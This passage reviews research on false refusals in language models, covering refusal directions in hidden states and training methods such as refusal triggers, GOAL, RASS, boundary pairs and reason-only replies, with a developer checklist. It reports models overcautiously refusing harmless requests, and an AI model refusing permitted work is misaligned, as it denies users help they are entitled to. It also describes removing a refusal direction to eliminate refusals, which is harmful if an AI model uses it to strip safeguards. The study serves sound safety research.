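Several of these studies change a model's behaviour by moving its hidden states along one direction, as Arditi and colleagues did in 2024. Reblitz-Richardson's results for Olmo-3-7B support Arditi and colleagues' view that a single direction controls refusal. Removing that direction lowered refusals on the test requests from 25% to zero and hardly affected moral judgements. Its cosine similarity with the corresponding direction in the base model was only 0.155, so most of it appeared in post-training.

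Even a single direction comes from several parts of the model, though not all of them are needed. The hidden state entering layer l is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of two components in each earlier layer, which makes 2l + 1 contributions, counting layers from zero. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found that steering the outputs of a subset of these components has the same effect as steering their sum.

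Other results challenge the idea that there is only one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* summarises, found whole cones of directions that can control refusal. A cone contains every combination

r = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + aₖrₖ, with no a below zero

so if the cone has more than one dimension, there are infinitely many directions to choose from. Joad and colleagues found that after they removed one refusal direction, other components of refusal remained. They attribute the similar effects of their eleven directions to a shared core of internal features, with further features that shape the style of each kind of refusal.

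The direction a researcher finds may also represent harmfulness instead of refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues found that steering a model along the harmfulness direction could make it interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing that judgement. A model might therefore refuse the Python question because it represents the question as harmful, or despite representing it as harmless. These faults would need different repairs, and a researcher cannot distinguish them by the refusal rate alone.

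Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that a probe using the full hidden state distinguished refusal from compliance better than any single direction did (about 0.85 against 0.73), except in one small model.

Xu and colleagues took 13 messages that the model refused when phrased as statements but not when phrased as questions followed by "Yes". For each message, they took the difference between the model's internal states for the two versions and isolated the part that lay along the change from statement to question. Adding this part back restored refusal in 11 cases, but in only one after they removed its component along the refusal direction, so that direction clearly mattered. However, when they averaged the 13 parts into one fixed correction, it restored refusal in only two of 15 new cases. A correction averaged from the full differences restored refusal in 11 of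 the 15, but also added two refusals among 26 harmless controls. The useful change may vary from prompt to prompt, but the two corrections also differed in size, which could explain some of the gap.

Much of the disagreement arises because studies use different tests. Adding a large multiple of one direction shows that it is enough to change the outcome, but not that the model normally relies on it alone. A probe tests how well a direction predicts individual outcomes, which is a harder standard to meet near the boundary. A direction computed from average states on clearly harmful and clearly harmless prompts may also miss whatever decides the borderline ones. The refusal direction is still a sensible first measurement when testing templates. If changing the template does not move the states along it, the researcher should still train a probe on refused and answered borderline prompts, then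 patch the states that differ to see whether they affect the reply.

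## Training a steadier boundary

Repairs applied while a model generates text leave its weights unchanged, so any shortcut it learned in training remains. Further training can remove the shortcut, but it can also create a worse one. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to refuse requests for political persuasion. Its refusal rate on such requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, and its average rate of unsafe replies on three general sets of harmful requests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But its refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts also rose, from 2% to 74%. All the training examples were requests the model was supposed to refuse, so the new errors came from how it generalised.

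### Refusal triggers

A harmful request usually has harmless parts too. Someone who asks for help with a fake testimonial video also mentions making a video, and may begin with "Can you help me". If training pairs the whole request with a refusal, the model can learn to associate the harmless parts with refusing. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls these parts refusal triggers.

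To isolate the triggers, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep everything else. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents out of the cabinet legally. They then fine-tuned several open models with a weighted loss:

loss = α × (loss on refusals of harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answers to harmless requests)

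With α at 0.2, a version of Llama 3 8B that had rarely refused anything went from refusing 3.6% of the triggers to refusing 71.4%. It refused 70.6% of paraphrases with the same content. The rate was 64.3% when GPT-4o could drop one detail and 45.4% when it could drop any number. The model had learned something broader than a set of phrases, so a user could not have avoided the false refusals just by rewording.

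Xue and colleagues also found that, in a model's hidden states, the harmless questions it refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they measured closeness after the safety training, at the last token of the prompt, where the hidden state already carries information about whether the model will refuse. Two prompts may be close there only because the model is about to refuse both. Measuring closeness in the original model would avoid this problem.

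They propose training the model to answer the triggers. They used 248 harmless requests made this way in place of about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a common training set. The table shows results for the Llama 3 model on JailbreakBench's harmful requests, their harmless counterparts and school mathematics problems. The d' values are calculated from the first two columns, assuming 100 requests of each kind and the usual correction for rates of 100%.

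| Training | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Mathematics refused | d' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.4 |
| Fine-tuning, Alpaca | 100% | 96% | 95.8% | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuning, triggers | 97% | 56% | 1.0% | 1.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, Alpaca | 100% | 67% | 0% | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, triggers | 95% | 18% | 0% | 2.5 |

The trigger data improved judgement with both training methods and made the model less ready to refuse than the Alpaca data did. In Xue and colleagues' fine-tuning results, false refusals of harmless counterparts rose from 10% before safety training to 56% after it, although they write that the trigger data brought false refusals below the earlier level. The model also answered slightly more harmful requests after training with the trigger data than with the Alpaca data.

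The model refused nearly all the mathematics problems in the second row. Triggers can't easily explain this, because the problems have little in common with harmful requests. The model seems to have become readier to refuse almost anything. The remedy also needs harmless training requests that closely match the triggers. When those requests came from triggers with one detail dropped, refusals on a set of ordinary dialogue prompts rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, almost as high as with Alpaca (57.2%).

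### How refusals of harmful requests affect harmless ones

False refusals can persist even when the training data includes sensitive but harmless requests with helpful answers. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) explains this through gradients. The gradient of a training example shows how its loss changes with each of the model's parameters, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. Refusals read much the same, so the gradients of harmful examples point in similar directions and add up over many steps. Helpful answers differ from one another, so their gradients are more scattered.

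For a sensitive but harmless request x, they compare the probability of a refusal with that of a helpful answer:

m(x) = ln P(refusal given x) − ln P(helpful answer given x)

This resembles the margin, except that it compares two particular replies. If ḡ is the average gradient of the harmful examples and η is the size of a small training step, the step changes m by approximately

change in m(x) ≈ η × (g_refuse − g_help) · ḡ

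Here g_refuse is the gradient for training the model to refuse x, and g_help is the gradient for training it to answer x. In Llama 2 7B, the gradients from harmful examples were more similar to g_refuse than to g_help, so each training step on harmful examples tends to make the model more likely to refuse x. If 1,000 such steps each raised the log-odds of refusal by 0.002 and nothing offset them, a model that refused a request 5% of the time would end up refusing it 28% of the time.

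The algebra is sound, but Chen and colleagues present it as a sufficient condition for false refusals, not their only cause. It also doesn't explain why sensitive requests are falsely refused more often than others. "I can't help with that" has the same wording whether the question is about Python or cake, so training on it may produce similar gradients in both cases. Comparing g_refuse for sensitive and plainly harmless requests would help settle this.

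Their remedy, GOAL, finds the ten main directions of the harmful examples' gradients. It then removes the part of each sensitive example's gradient g that lies along them:

new gradient = g − Pg

where P is the matrix that projects onto those ten directions. Learning to answer a sensitive request then no longer moves the parameters along the main directions of refusal. GOAL also adds a loss that pushes the hidden states of harmful and sensitive requests apart. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B on the same 500 examples: 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 sensitive. OKTest is a set of 300 harmless questions with alarming words, none of which were in the training data.

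| Version | OR-Bench-Hard not answered | OKTest not answered | Unsafe replies to 516 harmful requests | d' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 73.5% | 24.0% | 1 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.0% | 7.7% | 11 | 3.4 |
| GOAL | 23.0% | 3.0% | 7 | 4.0 |

The d' values are approximate because they use the last two sets and treat every safe reply to a harmful request as a refusal. They suggest that ordinary fine-tuning only made the model less ready to refuse, whereas GOAL also improved its judgement. But the two methods differ by only 14 replies on OKTest and four on the harmful requests, so a second training run could noticeably change the gap. Ordinary fine-tuning produced nearly four fifths of the improvement on OR-Bench-Hard. In Gemma 7B, it made the OR-Bench-Hard result slightly worse, while GOAL improved it.

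### Choosing training prompts by their hidden states

Most harmless prompts teach a model little about its boundary because it already answers them. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, developed a method called RASS to find more useful ones. A language model writes harmful requests and rewrites each into several harmless requests that still look suspicious. RASS then computes a direction in the target model's hidden states, after reducing them to a few dimensions:

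v = average state of harmless prompts that several models refuse − average state of harmful prompts

Each candidate's score is the cosine between v and the candidate's displacement from a harmful reference point. A high score means the candidate differs from harmful requests in the same way as known false refusals do. Scoring takes one pass through the model per prompt and doesn't require generating or judging a reply.

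The selection worked well for some models. Llama 2 7B refused 6.0% of the general pool but 61.3% of a test set chosen this way. The 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refused 1.6% and 2.1%, respectively. The test set combines selections made for several models, which may explain part of the difference between the two models.

Training on the selected prompts had much less effect. Pan and colleagues used 2,400 of them for direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4o's reply as preferred and the target model's own reply as rejected. On about 1,000 hard prompts from OR-Bench, Llama 2's refusal rate fell from 76.5% to 73.8% and Qwen 2.5's from 52.3% to 49.5%, shifts of only 0.14 and 0.11 in log-odds. Training on randomly chosen prompts had about half the effect, and the remaining difference of 1.3 points could easily be due to chance.

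The small effect may be partly due to the choice of rejected replies. If the target model already answered a prompt well, its good answer still became the rejected reply, and the model learned more from the pair about GPT-4o's style than about when to refuse. A developer could keep only the prompts that the target model refuses. The published training results cover only harmless prompts, so they can't show whether the models' judgement improved or they just became less ready to refuse.

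### Pairs that keep the topic and change the requested act

López-Ávila and colleagues include harmful prompts in both the training data and the test. The two prompts in each pair concern the same event or institution but differ in what the user wants done with it. In one pair, the user asks in the harmless prompt what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and in the harmful prompt asks the model to condemn the agency's enforcement of that policy as malicious. Another developer might allow both, so the pairs measure whether a model follows one particular content policy, which is often what a developer needs to know.

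The model generates its own training replies, which is why the method is called self-distillation. For requests it should refuse, Qwen3 8B received an added instruction to decline, and training used the refusals without that instruction. For the harmless prompts, the loss penalises any departure from the original model's token probabilities:

penalty = Σ p₀(token) × ln( p₀(token) / p(token) )

where p₀ is the original model's probability and p is the new one. The penalty is zero if the two models agree, so training preserves the original behaviour on these prompts while it adds refusals elsewhere.

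Adding 4,986 harmless prompts from such pairs to about 32,000 refusal examples had a large effect on held-out pairs.

| Training data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | d' | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals only | 1,414 of 1,539 | 507 of 1,539 | 1.84 | −0.48 |
| Refusals and harmless pair prompts | 1,350 of 1,539 | 64 of 1,539 | 2.89 | 0.29 |

The model made 443 fewer false refusals but answered 64 more requests that it should have refused. Its criterion, c, rose, so it was less ready to refuse, but that explains only part of the improvement. If d' had stayed at 1.84 while false refusals fell this far, the model would have refused only about 54% of the harmful prompts instead of 88%.

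The effect also appeared in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Adding the pair prompts to its training cut its refusal rate on harmless prompts from 82.0% to 28.7%, while its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 85.3% to 81.0%.

The improvement on political prompts did not extend to harmless questions like the Python one, though. In the matching experiment with Qwen3 8B, false refusals on XSTest stayed at 13.2%. The researchers reduced these refusals with a separate set of 11,955 harmless prompts that contain alarming words. But ten of the set's 18 prompt types match XSTest's ten categories, so XSTest is a weak test of whether the effect generalises.

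The source of the helpful answers also affected false refusals. With another set of harmless prompts, the false refusal rate on XSTest was 15.2% when the answers came from an outside dataset and 5.2% when the target model wrote them and WildGuard confirmed that they were not refusals. Unsafe replies increased modestly. WildGuard also judged the refusals in the final tests, so its mistakes could affect both the training data and the results.

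### Giving the reason without the refusal sentence

*Refuse without Refusal* mainly examines the wording of refusals in the training data. A typical refusal opens with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gives a reason. The researchers made versions of a set of 256 safety examples, each keeping different parts of the reply. They mixed each version with 1,024 ordinary examples and trained several base models on the mixtures.

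The table shows how often two of the models answered harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless ones from XSTest and OKTest. The d' values follow from these rates.

| Reply in the safety examples | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful answered | Harmless answered | d' | Mistral 7B: harmful answered | Harmless answered | d' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal sentence, then reason | 2% | 40% | 1.8 | 1% | 52% | 2.4 |
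| Reason, then refusal sentence | 2% | 56% | 2.2 | 3% | 60% | 2.1 |
| Reason only | 2% | 65% | 2.4 | 4% | 76% | 2.5 |
| Reason that names the requested act | 4% | 75% | 2.4 | 6% | 84% | 2.6 |

Removing the stock sentence from the training data made Llama better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Mistral's d' hardly changed, so it mostly just became less likely to refuse. Its small gain in d' disappears on a second set of harmful requests, where it answered none after training with the stock sentence and 6% after training on reasons only. *Refuse without Refusal* describes safety as comparable in the two conditions, which is fair for Llama but too favourable for Mistral.

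Length does not explain the results. A version that kept only the first sentence of the reason was about as short as the stock refusal but led to far fewer false refusals. The pattern held in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

Another control replaced the stock refusal sentence in Llama's safety examples with "Thank you for asking!" The model then answered only 45% of the harmless requests, compared with 40% with the refusal sentence and 65% with the reason alone. This is more surprising because the new opening doesn't mention danger or refusing. But it appeared only in examples where the model declined, so the model could have learned to produce it after alarming words and then give a reason for declining. Adding the same opening to the ordinary examples would test this explanation, because the opening would then no longer signal that the model should decline.

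Training on fifteen different refusal sentences caused fewer refusals of harmless requests than training on a single fixed one, but the model still answered only 55% of those requests. Repetition therefore accounts for only part of the effect.

In another experiment, the refusal sentence appeared only in examples that contained a particular word, such as "kill" or "shoot". The model then answered fewer harmless questions containing that word. The share fell from 88% to 72% for "shoot" and from 82% to 76% for "kill", a difference of only three questions out of 50. The results for "money" are less clear than the researchers suggest. The share of "money" questions answered fell from 60% to 42% even when the refusal sentence was attached to a different word, and was only slightly lower, at 36%, when it was attached to "money".

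A model trained this way may decline without using any of the phrases on a list of standard refusals. For example, when the Llama model was asked how to blow up a house, it said that doing so was illegal and dangerous and gave safety advice. If developers identify refusals by matching phrases, the training will seem to have increased harmful compliance when it only changed how the model declines.

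### Rewarding the safest useful answer

The other methods still train the model to choose between answering and declining. OpenAI's safe-completion training, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), instead scores the content of the reply. Its reinforcement-learning stage penalizes unsafe content more heavily the more severe it is, and rewards the model for helping either directly or indirectly, for instance by suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal.

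An invented scoring rule shows how this changes the incentive:

reward = usefulness − 2 × severity

If a user asks how to open a lock without its key, detailed instructions might score 1.0 for usefulness and 0.6 for severity, giving a reward of −0.2. A bare refusal scores 0 on both, so its reward is 0. A reply that explains how locks work and how to find a locksmith might score 0.6 for usefulness and 0.05 for severity, giving a reward of 0.5. The graded reward favours this third reply, whereas training limited to the first two would favour the refusal.

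OpenAI reports that the method improved safety on dual-use prompts (those with both legitimate and harmful uses), made the remaining failures less severe and substantially increased helpfulness. The evidence includes controlled experiments and a comparison of GPT-5 with the earlier model o3. The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence because the two models differ in much more than their safety training.

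The GPT-5 family still produced false refusals as of August 2026, as GPT-5 mini's results on OR-Bench-Hard show. Safe-completion training could explain why GPT-5 mini tends to open with a refusal phrase and then answer, but the screening that recorded this habit did not investigate its cause.

d' and c are poor measures of this method, since a useful but limited reply to a harmful request would count as a miss. It is better to measure the severity of replies to unsafe requests and the usefulness of replies to safe ones. If usefulness rises and severity does not, the model's judgement has improved. If both rise, it may only have become more willing to help.

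A graded reward may also make flips less disruptive for users. If a small change in wording moves the model from a full answer to a general explanation, the user loses less than if it moves the model to a refusal. However, the reward does not by itself ensure that two paraphrases get equally useful answers, so developers still need to test for that. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more conservative and keeps the boundary in place while adjusting the model's internal states during generation to make refusals more constructive.

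### Costs and tests under changed wording

Safe-completion training is probably the most demanding of these methods because it needs reinforcement learning and a reliable way to grade both harm and usefulness. The table compares the others.

| Method | Data in the main experiment | Main extra work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to refusal triggers | 248 harmless requests, plus refusals | Removing the harmful intent from each training request |
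| GOAL | 500 examples | Computing a separate gradient for each of 200 harmful examples |
| RASS | 2,400 preference pairs | Generating a large pool of prompts and reading hidden states |
| Boundary pairs | 4,986 harmless prompts, plus about 32,000 refusals | Writing a precise policy and generating prompts on both sides of it |
| Reason-only replies | 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones | Rewriting the refusals |

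None of these experiments fully tests whether the boundary holds when prompts are reworded. Xue and colleagues paraphrased their triggers to diagnose the problem but did not report the same test after the remedy. López-Ávila and colleagues say that their held-out political pairs, which came from an earlier version of the prompt generator, shouldn't count as a paraphrase test. *Refuse without Refusal* comes closest for harmful prompts. On four benchmarks that include misleading or unusual phrasings, models trained on reasons alone complied about as often as models trained on the full refusal (20% versus 21% for Llama, 15% versus 16% for Mistral).

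The main experiments also compare data and training methods without comparing chat templates. A better result in the standard format may not carry over to another format. Budathoki and colleagues' plain-text students stayed fairly safe in the chat format but became less safe outside it. López-Ávila and colleagues changed the DeepSeek-distilled model's template during training so that the reasoning stayed in the target text. A developer who makes a similar change should test the model with the template users will get.

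### An order of work for developers

1. **Find out whether training is the right repair.** Compare the token IDs with the reference format and log any refusals that come from a separate filter. New weights won't correct either problem.
2. **Write the pairs and split them by topic.** For each false refusal, add several paraphrases and a similar request that the model should decline. Keep whole topics out of training, because paraphrases of one request in both training and test data would make the model look steadier than it is.
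3. **Start with ordinary fine-tuning.** Combine the harmless requests with answers that the model itself wrote, and keep enough harmful examples to preserve correct refusals. Vary the openings of the refusals, or train on reasons that name the requested act.
4. **Change the training method only if d' stays flat.** GOAL and reinforcement learning are worth trying if false refusals fall only because the model also declines fewer harmful requests.
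5. **Choose a checkpoint using both kinds of error, and repeat the training with another seed.** López-Ávila and colleagues found that two seeds could differ by 8 percentage points on XSTest and 6.5 points on the harmless side of the pairs.

After training, the developer should rerun these checks on the old and new models:

- safe and unsafe requests from each benchmark, with d' and c as well as the refusal rates
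- paraphrase clusters, along with repeated runs of the unchanged wording
- the released chat template with and without a system message, in conversations of one and several turns, and with any other format that users can reach
- a hand-labelled sample of replies, since training may have changed how the model declines
- ordinary tasks such as mathematics, where a refusal would reveal a much broader problem
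- any probe or refusal direction that the product uses
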